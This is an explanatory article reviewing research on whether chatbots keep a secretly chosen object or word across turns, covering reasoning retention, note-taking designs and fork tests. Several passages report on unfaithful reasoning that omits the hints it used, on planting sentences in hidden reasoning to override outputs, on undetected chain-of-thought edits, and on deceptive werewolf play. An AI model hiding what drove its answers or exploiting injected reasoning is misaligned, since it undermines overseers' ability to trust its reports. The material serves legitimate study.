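| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
| Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped |

Sonnet 4.5, which hosted the Hangman game in November 2025, is on the losing side of this line.

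A program that uses a newer Claude model still has to send the thinking blocks back, and it can easily lose them by accident. On most recent models, the readable part of a block is empty by default. The full reasoning is in an encrypted field called the signature, which Anthropic's servers decode when the block returns. A program that removes blocks with no text would therefore delete the model's choice, and Anthropic specifically tells developers to return these blocks. The returned blocks also take up space in the context, and Anthropic charges for them as input.

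OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, write their reasoning in one channel and their reply in another. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says to drop all the reasoning once the model has given a final reply and the next turn begins. But whoever runs the model assembles its context and can leave the reasoning in, as Baldelli and colleagues did in some of their games with GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

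The same freedom exists with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Whoever runs one can edit its chat template, the script that usually turns the list of messages into the text the model reads. The object chosen in a game could therefore carry over to the next turn on one company's servers but not on another's, even with the same model. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, reproduces a diagram from GLM's developer, Z.AI, in which reasoning lasts through the tool calls of one turn and starts afresh in the next. Fireworks AI also lets programs preserve the reasoning between turns. The diagram is weak evidence of how every version of GLM behaves.

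OpenAI, Anthropic and the gpt-oss format all treat a chain of tool calls as a single turn and keep the reasoning until the model gives its final reply. Suppose a program played the guesser, and the model had to call a tool to receive each new question and submit its answer. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then keep the elephant in its context until the game ended. If a person typed the same questions, the elephant would be gone after the first reply.

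### What the apps do

These rules cover APIs, and a chat app is a separate program that may handle its context differently. Anthropic comes closest to describing its own app in its *Migration guide*, which says that claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code already keep the earlier history intact. Together with the defaults for newer Claude models, this suggests that a secret chosen in Claude's app now survives to the next turn. But the guide is explaining which developers need to change their code, and it makes no promise about what the app retains.

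OpenAI's `reasoning.context` is likewise a setting for developers, and ChatGPT may not use the same default. An app can also shorten a long conversation or pass a message to a different model without the user noticing. The transcripts from November 2025 are better evidence about apps than the API rules, but they come from models that have since been replaced. Baldelli and colleagues encourage readers to repeat their test, which takes only a few messages.

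### When there is nothing to keep

Retention does not help if the model never writes the choice down. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple request without hidden reasoning, and no effort setting guarantees any. "Think of an object, but don't tell me what it is" is a very simple request, so Claude may answer it without writing down an object. Opus 4.8 keeps earlier reasoning by default but, like some other models, does not reason until a developer turns reasoning on.

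Older Claude models have a fixed budget of reasoning tokens and reason on every request, but most of them drop the reasoning after each turn. Opus 4.5 can reason on every request and, unlike most of the others, keeps its reasoning, which makes it unusually well suited to this game.

A model that skips its reasoning in the first turn may begin to reason later, when a question is harder. If asked whether the object is heavier than a piano, it might choose an elephant in its reasoning, and the program could carry that choice forward from then on. But the elephant would have to fit earlier answers that did not depend on it, so the game would fail the first condition for a commitment. Anthropic suggests that developers who want more reasoning add a phrase such as "Please think hard before responding" to a message. For a game, an explicit instruction to choose the object in the reasoning would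 probably work better, since a model can reason at length about the rules without choosing anything.

### Blocks that another model cannot read

Changing models halfway through a game can also lose the object. Each Claude model can read reasoning blocks from certain other models, and the API drops any that the current model cannot read. If a game starts on Fable 5.1 and moves to Opus 5.5, Opus receives the visible messages but not the reasoning that names the elephant. Switching in the other direction on Anthropic's own API keeps the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's API keeps reasoning when a conversation moves to a more capable model in the same family and removes it when the conversation moves to a less capable model or a different family.

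A program may switch models without the user asking. Some programs pass a request to a second model when a safety filter stops the first, and others choose a model for each message to save money. Anthropic warns that the new model "re-plans without that reasoning", so in a game of twenty questions it would improvise or choose a new object that fits the answers so far. The API drops the reasoning blocks without returning an error, although a developer can ask for a list of the dropped blocks.

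Switching back to Fable 5.1 could make matters worse. Anthropic advises developers to keep sending the blocks that the current model cannot read, so that a model that can read them still receives them. The elephant should therefore reappear in Fable's context when the game returns to it. If Opus had told the user in the meantime that the object was made of metal, Fable would have to contradict either its recorded choice or the transcript.

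### Reasoning tied to its history

Fable 5.1 introduced a stricter rule. Its blocks are valid only if everything before them is unchanged, including the system prompt (the hidden passage p), the list of tools and every earlier message. The API uses the signature to check this when a program sends a block back. If something has changed, it rejects the request by default, though a developer can have it drop the affected blocks instead.

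Anthropic gives two reasons for the check. The first is to stop anyone from taking reasoning written under one set of instructions and replaying it under a different, possibly hostile set, where a model might treat it as its own conclusions about the new situation. The second, given in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, is to protect against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Someone with a copied block of reasoning could presumably place it in a conversation designed to make the model write out its contents. OpenAI also cites distillation as a reason for its own version of the check, which starts with GPT-6.2.

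Anthropic enforces the rule by default on Fable 5.1 for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. It has extended the rule to new accounts that use Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

A small change to a game could break this rule. Suppose a developer puts "Questions left: 14" in the system prompt and updates the number every turn. The system prompt comes before all the reasoning, so each update invalidates every block, including the one with the elephant. If the developer has told the API to drop invalid blocks, the game continues without an error but loses its object at the second turn. The developer can avoid this by leaving the system prompt unchanged and adding the new count as a message at the end. Editing the fifth question would do less damage because the first block comes before it and stays valid.

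The rule also prevents a program from rewriting the encrypted reasoning to replace the elephant with a giraffe, or moving the block into a game that opened differently. A program can still run a fork test, because new messages at the end don't affect the blocks before them. But the signature doesn't stop a program from deleting the choice. Each block records the one before it, so the API can detect a gap in the middle of the sequence, but it allows a program to remove blocks from the beginning.

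### Clearing and compaction

In a guessing game, the first reasoning block, h₁, matters most. Programs clear old reasoning to save space, and Anthropic's tool for this removes the oldest blocks first. A game that keeps only its three latest blocks would lose h₁ after a few questions.

The object would survive if the model had repeated it in later reasoning. When the model reasons about whether an elephant fits in a shoebox, it will probably name the elephant again, so the newer block will also contain the choice. But Anthropic notes that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. A few easy questions in a row might produce no new reasoning while the clearing tool removes the old, and the last mention of the elephant would be lost.

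Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. In the simplest version that Anthropic recommends, the program starts again with a single message containing the summary and the user's next instruction. It sends none of the earlier reasoning, so the model reasons afresh from the summary. An accurate summary of the guessing game might list every question and answer but omit the object the chatbot chose, because the chatbot never told the user what it was.

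Twenty short questions would not fill the context of a current model, so compaction is unlikely to interrupt a game played on its own. The risk is greater when a user starts the game near the end of a long working session, or when the secret has to last much longer, as with a simulated patient whom a medical student questions over many hours. Anthropic's compaction service lets developers write the summary instructions, so they could ask it to preserve any secret the model has chosen. The summary would then include the elephant as ordinary text, which the model could read even without its original reasoning.

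## How well do models keep a secret choice when given private notes?

A compaction summary that names the elephant works as a private note. Baldelli and colleagues built chatbots that write such notes during a game, and compared them with chatbots that have only the transcript and chatbots that keep all their hidden reasoning. In Hangman, how a chatbot stored the secret mattered far more than model size.

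### Two games and a fork test

A script plays against the model so that every game follows the same rules. In Hangman, the model must privately choose an English word, and the script has six lives. After each guess, the model must show the blanks and revealed letters, the lives left and the letters guessed so far. The script guesses letters at random, with common ones such as E and T more likely.

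In the other game, the Diagnosis Simulator, the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and the script plays a trainee doctor. The script tells the model to choose a condition that is "random, realistic, but non-obvious" and then asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms taken from DDXPlus, a dataset of conditions and symptoms built for automatic diagnosis.

After four turns (the opening message and three questions), the program runs a fork test, which continues the conversation in six separate copies. In one copy, the program prompts the model to reveal its secret. In each of the other five, it prompts the model for a plain yes or no on whether the secret is a particular word or condition. One of the five candidates is the revealed secret, and the other four are chosen to fit everything in the transcript. For Hangman, the program searches a word list for words of the right length that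 have the revealed letters in the right places and none of the letters the model has ruled out. If the search finds too few, a language model generates more.

The model passes if it says "yes" to the secret it revealed and "no" to the other four candidates. It fails regardless of its answers if the secret appeared in the transcript before the script asked for it.

A model with no secret can pass by luck. If it said "yes" to each candidate independently with probability q, it would pass with probability q(1 − q)⁴. This probability is highest when q is one fifth, at 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8 per cent. A score near 8 per cent is therefore no evidence that a design can hold a secret.

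Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for every combination of design, model and game. They tested four open-weight models that can reason before replying: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 32 billion and 235 billion. They set the temperature to 0.3, which makes a model's most likely words even more likely. For example, if "lamp" has a 40 per cent chance and "clock" 25 per cent at a temperature of 1, "lamp" is 1.6 times as likely as "clock". At 0.3, it is about 4.8 times as likely.

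### What each design lets the model read

In the simplest design, the program discards the hidden reasoning after every turn, and the model reads only the transcript. The chatbot is then a public-only agent, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

Four more designs add a retrieval memory, software that stores pieces of past conversation and puts the most relevant ones back into the context. Mem0 extracts short facts from recent messages, A-Mem attaches keywords and tags to each stored note, LightMem compresses the conversation into summaries, and MemoryOS moves older exchanges into longer-term storage. All four build their records from the public conversation, which doesn't contain a secret the model hasn't revealed.

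Another design keeps all the hidden reasoning in the context for the whole game. Baldelli and colleagues treat its performance as an upper bound for methods that keep less in context.

The remaining designs give the model a note with three headings: goals and plans, facts and knowledge, and active notes. The note starts empty, and the program includes it in the hidden instructions at every turn. With self-managed notes, the model has tools for editing the note and decides when to use them. Its instructions say that its reasoning will be gone after it replies, so it should save whatever it will need.

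With fixed-step notes, the model can read the note but not change it. After every reply, the program makes a second call to a language model, which only updates the note. This updater reads the old note, the conversation, the new reply and the hidden reasoning behind that reply. It can therefore copy a word that the model chose in its reasoning into the note before the program discards the reasoning.

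Baldelli and colleagues also tested three ways for the model to edit its private notes. It could overwrite the whole note, add and delete single lines, or make small patches in the style of a code editor. The patching tools reject an edit if the text to be replaced is missing or ambiguous.

### A game with "planet" in the note

One of the games they print has GPT-OSS 120B hosting Hangman with self-managed notes that it overwrites. By the time of the fork, the player had guessed D, A and T. The note then contained, in slightly shortened form:

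| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goals and plans | Host the game; word chosen; track lives and guesses |
| Facts and knowledge | Secret word: planet. Six letters. Five lives left. Guessed: D, A, T. Pattern: _ _ a _ _ t |
| Active notes | D is not in the word; A is third; T is sixth; awaiting the next guess |

The entries agree with one another. "Planet" has an A in third place and a T in sixth, and the one wrong guess used up one of six lives. At the fork, the player knows only the pattern and that the word has no D, so "peanut", "quaint", "claret" and "learnt" would also fit. A host with "planet" in its note can answer "yes" to that word and "no" to the other four in separate copies of the conversation, because every copy contains the same note.

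The retrieval memories held nothing comparable. In one game, Mem0 stored that the user wanted to guess the letter H and wanted a lowercase English word. LightMem stored that the user told the host to choose a word privately. Neither stored a secret word for the model to look up.

### Scores in Hangman

The table gives the percentage of games each model passed. For both kinds of notes, it shows the version that overwrites the whole note.

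| Design | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Mem0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| A-Mem | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| LightMem | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| All reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Self-managed notes | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Fixed-step notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

With only the transcript, the models passed 2 to 12 per cent of games, about what chance would produce. Models with retrieval memories did no better, at 0 to 14 per cent. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that looking up past information is a different ability from maintaining a hidden state, but their comparison doesn't quite isolate that difference, because the updater in the fixed-step design read the model's hidden reasoning while the retrieval memories worked from the public conversation. If Mem0 had received the reasoning too,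 it might have stored "planet" as readily as it stored the letter H.

Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of games when it managed its own notes and 92 per cent when a fixed step updated them. It could evidently use a word in its note, so it probably struggled to write the word down. Baldelli and colleagues say self-managed notes generally do poorly because models struggle to reason and choose tools at the same time.

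Overwriting the note, the simplest editing method, was usually the most reliable. With fixed-step notes, GPT-OSS 20B passed 76 per cent of games when it overwrote the note, 56 per cent when it added and deleted lines, and 30 per cent when it made patches. A patch that fails on the first turn would leave the note without a secret word, which may explain part of the low score with patches. Qwen3 235B passed every game with all three methods. With self-managed notes, it passed 92 per cent with patches and 78 per cent by overwriting.

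Small gaps in the table mean little, since each game counts for two percentage points. Baldelli and colleagues reran three of the designs on GPT-OSS 120B with the fork after two, four, six or eight turns. The version that kept its reasoning scored 94 to 100 per cent, although it had earlier scored 82 per cent with the same four-turn fork. Fixed-step notes scored 96 to 98 per cent and the transcript-only chatbot 8 to 18. The large advantage of storing the secret is therefore reliable, at least for games of this length, but the ranking of the two best designs is not.

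### The simulated patient

All the designs that worked in Hangman did worse with the patient, except for fixed-step notes on GPT-OSS 120B, which came close to their Hangman score:

| Design | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| A-Mem | 4 | 32 | 12 | 28 |
| LightMem | 0 | 38 | 10 | 10 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
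| All reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Self-managed notes | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Fixed-step notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

GPT-OSS 120B passed 54 per cent of games with its reasoning kept and 96 per cent with fixed-step notes, so keeping the reasoning did not set an upper bound on performance. The order of events may explain the gap. A Hangman host has to show the right number of blanks in its first reply, so it has a reason to choose a word at once, but a model playing a patient can open the session without having settled on a disease. If its hidden reasoning names no disease, keeping that reasoning does not preserve a choice, whereas an updater with an empty note might pick a disease and record it before the first question. But Qwen3 235B passed more games with its reasoning kept (82 per cent) than with fixed-step notes (56 per cent), so the order of events cannot fully explain the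 results.

GPT-OSS 120B's score of 50 per cent with Mem0 could reflect its preference for sarcoidosis rather than partial success at keeping a secret choice. If the model reveals sarcoidosis in one copy, confirms it in another and rejects less familiar candidates in the rest, it passes without having chosen anything for that game. The same preference may also explain the 26 per cent it scored with only the transcript.

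Qwen3 32B passed 16 per cent of games with all its reasoning kept and 18 per cent with fixed-step notes, hardly more than the 12 per cent it passed with the transcript alone. Playing the patient, it usually failed by naming the condition in the conversation before the script asked for it, and a better record of the secret does not prevent that.

### Four ways to fail

Baldelli and colleagues call this failure "leakage" and sort the games without leaks into three further types. In over-confirmation, the model says "yes" to the secret it revealed and to at least one other candidate, for example confirming both "planet" and "peanut". In state substitution, it denies the word it revealed and confirms a different one. In all denial, it says "no" to every candidate, including the word it revealed.

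The type of failure depended on the model and the game. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny everything, especially when playing the patient. GPT-OSS 120B also denied everything as the patient, but as the Hangman host it often confirmed several words. Both patterns also appeared in Huang and colleagues' number-guessing game.

A denial can be the more truthful answer. If a model hasn't chosen a word, "no" is a correct reply to "Is the secret word 'peanut'?", and its false statement came earlier, when it said or implied that it had chosen one. Each "yes" would add another false statement. The test counts both denial and over-confirmation as failures, which is reasonable for measuring secret-keeping, but the difference would matter to a user.

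Baldelli and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 32B leaked its diagnosis because safety training had taught it to be open and helpful. They didn't test this, and a general habit of openness is not enough to explain the leak, since the same model passed 94 per cent of Hangman games when its reasoning was kept. The patient's instructions may have contributed, because they invite the model to add a short running summary to each answer, and a summary of symptoms is a natural place to name the disease. Running the game without the summary would test this.

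### The cost in tokens

Baldelli and colleagues counted the tokens each design adds to the context at every turn, beyond the public conversation. Notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while the kept reasoning took about ten times as many as the other methods and grew with every turn. A model that wrote 300 tokens of reasoning per turn would be reading 5,700 tokens of old reasoning by the twentieth turn, most of it about questions answered much earlier.

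This measure makes the fixed-step notes look better than they should because it leaves out the second call that updates them. That call runs after every turn, even when nothing needs changing, and processes the conversation, the note, the latest reasoning and the reply. Self-managed notes avoid the extra call when the model decides nothing has changed, but they were much less reliable.

In a short game, keeping the reasoning takes up little of a current model's context. Baldelli and colleagues capped the output at 2,048 tokens per turn, so four turns could add at most about 8,000 tokens. Some developers now keep earlier reasoning by default, which suggests they find the extra tokens acceptable at least some of the time. Notes have a clearer advantage in long conversations, where old reasoning may have to be dropped to make room.

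### Did the earlier answers fit the secret?

In the game about "planet", suppose the player had next guessed N and the model had replied that there was no N. At the fork, the model could still pass by revealing "planet", confirming it and rejecting the other candidates. Baldelli and colleagues describe no check that the replies before the fork fitted the revealed secret. The program makes sure that the alternatives fit the transcript, but it adds the revealed word to the list whether or not it fits.

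This falls short of their definition of consistency, which covers every reply. A score of 98 per cent means that the model stuck to one name in 49 games out of 50 when the script asked about names, but it could have misplaced a letter in some of those games. The missing check would be easy to add for Hangman, since a program can compare the revealed word with the displayed pattern and the rejected letters. It would be harder for the patient, because a person with a given disease may or may not have a cough.

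Judged by the four conditions for a commitment, the notes do well on storage. The printed notes contain the secret before the fork, and the high scores show that it reached the later turns. The scores also show that the model's answers to "Is it X?" questions agreed with a single secret, but these questions only require comparing two names. To answer whether "planet" contains an N, or whether a patient with Lyme disease has a fever, the model has to work something out from the secret, and it can get this wrong even when it can see the secret.

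The games were also short. At the latest fork, after eight turns, the player would have asked only seven questions. The updater overwrites the note at every turn and could drop or alter the word each time, so even a small risk per turn would be much more visible in a game of twenty questions or an hour-long consultation.

### An object in plain view

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in a much longer yes-no game of up to 250 comparisons, where it had contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, the January 2026 version of their paper, reports that it still did so in 158 when they restated its object at every question. When they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects, it did so in 145.

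These contradictions are less serious than they sound. A pass rate of 27.5 per cent over 250 questions corresponds to an error on about one question in 200, if errors are equally likely throughout. A model with that error rate would answer twenty questions without a contradiction about nine times in ten. But the scoring is lenient, because a game passes if any object fits all the answers, even if it isn't the one the model was given.

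Huang and colleagues interpret the improvement as confirmation that the main obstacle is holding the object internally, but their results only partly support this. With both aids, nearly three in four games still ended in a contradiction, so much of the difficulty must lie in applying a known object to a long series of questions. GPT-4o is also an old model that answers without hidden reasoning, so newer models may make fewer of these errors.

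The same paper tested reasoning models on the number trick. DeepSeek-R1 named a matching pair in all 150 trials, o3-mini in 145, QwQ-32B in 135 and o4-mini in only 54. The earlier version of the paper reported only 59 for R1, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the trick is run.

Even the perfect score doesn't show a model keeping a secret across turns. Huang and colleagues wrote all the model's earlier replies, including the claim to have thought of four numbers. The model first gets to choose numbers at the final question, when it can invent four, work through every step in its reasoning and report a matching pair. The score shows that a reasoning model can keep track of numbers it has written down within a single turn, which Huang and colleagues call a bypass rather than an internal memory.

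### Games in which the model chooses nothing

In their version of twenty questions, Badola and colleagues give the model a list of attributes for every possible word. Their programmed questioner sets traps, such as guessing a word that earlier answers have already excluded. A model that hasn't chosen a word can avoid these traps by checking the transcript against the list. Their benchmark also includes a version of Wordle, but there the program holds the secret word and the model guesses.

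Many experiments give the model its secret instead of letting it choose one. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models can learn to ask better questions, uses a second model to answer them. The second model's instructions name the secret, so it never has to choose or remember one. This is sensible for studying questions, and it also works for guessing games, where an ordinary program can draw the word at random to avoid the model's tendency to pick certain words.

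A model can still give away a secret it has been handed. In the party game The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one word related to it, and the chameleon has to blend in. If the others unmask the chameleon, it can still guess the secret word. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, found that language models usually identified the chameleon but won far less often than a trivially simple strategy would allow, because their clues revealed too much. Like Qwen3 32B when it named its own diagnosis, they had trouble concealing the secret, not remembering it.

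Hidden-role games test whether models can keep a secret from opponents who are trying to uncover it. In *WOLF* (2025), models play Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. Each model has a private scratchpad that the researchers can see but the other players can't. In one example, a werewolf notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, while publicly casting suspicion on Raj. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that *WOLF*'s werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of turns, and that the other players judged honesty correctly only about 52 per cent of the time. *WOLF* takes the speakers' own reports of their honesty as the truth, so both figures depend on models describing their intentions accurately.

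MafiaScope, an instrument for the similar game Mafia, comes closer to the fork test. After each public statement, it copies a player's context and asks what that player believes about the others' roles, but keeps the answers out of the game. As *Confident at the moment of action* points out, the program deals the roles at the start, and each player tries to infer other players' roles. A werewolf that loses its scratchpad may forget whom it suspected, but its instructions still include its own role.

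## How can one tell that the recorded choice governs the answers?

A Hangman host with "planet" in its note could still ignore the note when the player guesses a letter. Baldelli and colleagues compared chatbots with and without notes, and their scores show that a note helps a model stick to one name. But they never changed the word in a note, so they could not tell whether the replies would change too. A researcher who controls the context can make that change. A player who sees only the transcript has to rely on less direct tests, such as regenerating replies or asking the chatbot for proof.

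### Swapping the elephant for a teapot

Suppose a chatbot has written "Secret object: elephant" in its note and told the player that it is ready. The researcher copies the conversation, changes "elephant" to "teapot" in one copy, and asks "Is it alive?" in both. The transcripts are identical, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the note. Because the program samples each reply, the researcher has to repeat the question many times in each copy and compare the rates:

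effect of the note = P(yes | "elephant" in the note) − P(yes | "teapot" in the note)

If the note governs the answers, the model always answers "yes" for the elephant and "no" for the teapot, and the effect is 1. If the model ignores the note and answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time in both copies, the effect is 0. The effect measures the third condition for a commitment, that the answers would have differed if the object had been different.

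The researcher also needs questions that have the same answer for both objects, such as "Is it bigger than a coin?", where the model's answer should not change. The swap should come early in the game. Once the model has said that its object is alive, a teapot in the note contradicts the transcript, and a "yes" to "Does it eat grass?" may only show that the model is staying consistent with its earlier answer. The replacement should be an object that the model rarely picks. A model that strongly favours elephants could answer correctly for an elephant without using the note, and only the copy with the teapot would reveal this.

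Any edit might disturb a model, whatever the edit means, so *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo. In one version of a task, a program changes an intermediate value, works out the new correct answer and checks whether the model's answer follows. In another, the program makes an edit that preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. In the guessing game, the placebo could reword the note as "The object I picked is an elephant". The experiment also needs a rule for replies that fit neither object, such as a complaint that the notes look wrong. The paper counts missing or unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit, and reports that this gives a larger estimated gap than leaving them out.

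Deleting the note changes the form of the context as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines this problem in a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting the model's reasoning short changed many decisions, which suggested that the decisions depended strongly on it. But a comparison with neutral filler text showed that part of the effect came from the altered format, and that the content had only a modest influence. A researcher who wants to remove the elephant should therefore replace it with something irrelevant instead of just deleting it.

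Researchers can run these tests on any note their own program stores as plain text and on the reasoning of open-weight models. They cannot rewrite the signed reasoning blocks of the newest closed models.

### Do answers follow edited reasoning?

Most of the evidence comes from edits to hidden reasoning, not to notes in a game. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open-weight models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each request had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers then planted a sentence in the hidden reasoning, as though the model had written it, to the effect that it should leave Einstein out. The reason was either mild (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name) or extreme (hatred of humans). The table gives the percentage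 of lists that still contained the expected item:

| Model | No planted sentence | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

A single sentence planted in the reasoning usually overcame a preference of more than 99 per cent. This suggests that a note containing "teapot" could govern the answers even in a model that usually picks an elephant. But the planted sentence was an instruction about the reply the model was about to write, whereas a noun in a note only implies what the answers should be, and the model has to work out each answer from it. DeepSeek-R1 also kept the expected item in more than two fifths of its lists when the reason was mild, so text in the reasoning does not always determine the reply.

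The location of the text also mattered in a small case study by Hao and colleagues, who put the same hint in three places. When the hint was in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's wish. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to it as something in "the assistant's think section". The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" only when the hint was in its reasoning. Private notes often sit in the system prompt, so a chatbot may treat its recorded elephant as information about the game rather than its own decision. This hardly matters in twenty questions, as long as the answers are consistent with the elephant.

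*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) comes closer to swapping one noun. It tests a model that writes out its reasoning before making navigation decisions from images. In an earlier test, replacing the whole reasoning text changed the decisions, but the model might have copied the words "turn right" without following the argument. So the researchers replaced only the words for directions, such as "turn left" with "turn right", and left the description of the scene alone. Performance still dropped sharply, though slightly less than before. They suggest that the untouched description, which still matched the image, pulled the model back towards the right answer. Earlier answers in a guessing game could similarly pull a chatbot back towards its original object, which is another reason to swap the object before the questions begin.

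Other experiments, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that reasoning text made surprisingly little difference. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and saw no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps in some open models had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The essay acknowledges that results from smaller open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

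These findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. A math problem stays in the context, so a model that loses half its reasoning can still solve it from the question. The prompt "Think of an object" doesn't name an object, so a model that doesn't use the note can rely only on its tendency to favor certain objects and on whatever the transcript implies.

### Do models notice the edit?

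A model that recognised the teapot as a forgery might stop playing normally, and the swap would then measure its reaction to tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B could detect such edits. They altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the models which ones had changed. Models that weren't warned about possible edits did no better than guessing. Warned models usually did only slightly better, and even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were statistically no better than chance.

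The models were also about as good at recognising edits to other models' reasoning as edits to their own, which suggests that they look for oddities in the text and have no special memory of having written it. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases. For a removed or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits.

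A swapped noun might be easier for a model to notice than a paraphrase. Napa and colleagues cite informal experiments in which models were more likely to flag edits that affected a decision or contradicted an instruction. If the swap happens before the first question, though, the new noun, such as "teapot", contradicts nothing in the context. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models because their interfaces do not let outsiders supply the reasoning.

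### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A model that writes "I'll go with an elephant" may have settled on the elephant before it wrote any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simpler decision, whether to call a tool in response to a request. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the decision before the first token of reasoning. Across two small open models and two sets of test cases, the probe distinguished decisions to call a tool from decisions not to almost perfectly in three of the four combinations and very well in the fourth. Its early predictions matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

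The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. A push of similar strength in an unrelated direction reversed none. When the push changed the decision, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available adjusted the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it could not play the song. With the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

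Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing the model while it reasoned and answered, so the reversals do not isolate the effect of its state before reasoning. The probe's accuracy is better evidence of an early leaning, but even with more than 80 per cent agreement, the leaning changed along the way in some cases.

The evidence in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) is thinner. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and allowing it thousands of tokens of reasoning barely helped. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17 per cent of readings on unrelated text. It also answered "walk"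 at that point in five of the six runs that ended with "drive".

But at the very start of the reply, the oracle gave the answer "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended that way, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the decision preceded the reasoning. The oracle's results also depended on how the question was worded. In a check where the answer had already appeared in the text, it succeeded in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" and in 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended. Jo calls these results preliminary.

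Researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" when it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer. Jo cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had demonstrably used only 25 to 39 per cent of the time. The problem seems to depend on the task, since Dhoot, replicating work by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models, found that models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely when a hint required real computation. A model that needs to work something out in writing has less opportunity to hide it.

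### An explanation and a record

These findings are a serious problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it did something, but they matter much less for a recorded object, because the later answers do not depend on why the model chose it. A person who picks an elephant on impulse and then invents a reason for it can still play an honest game. Similarly, if a model leaned towards elephants before it wrote a word, and its reasoning presented that leaning as a careful decision, the note would still contain the elephant.

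The early leaning cannot replace the note either, because it is the same in every game with the same opening text. If sampling puts "elephant" in the note of one such game and "giraffe" in the note of another, only the notes distinguish the games. If the later answers in each game fit the animal in its note, the model must be using the note.

The model's reasoning can still become unfaithful again at the next turn. Asked whether the object has a long neck, the model might reason "It's a giraffe, so yes" after already settling on "yes" for another reason, perhaps because the player's earlier questions pointed that way. Reading the reasoning would not reveal this, but changing the recorded giraffe to an elephant would, because the model would still answer "yes". This test shows only how a model normally behaves, since direct interference with the network can still override the record. Ou (2026),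 in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered activations so that models wrote about a planted topic even when the text in their context named the real one.

### What a player can learn by regenerating

A player cannot edit the chatbot's notes, but in many apps can regenerate its replies. Regenerating the reveal and regenerating the opening turn test different things:

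| What the player regenerates | If nothing is kept | If a note or the reasoning is kept |
|---|---|---|
| The reveal | The object can change each time | The object stays the same |
| The opening turn, followed by a reveal | The object can change each time | The object can change with each new opening, then stays the same |

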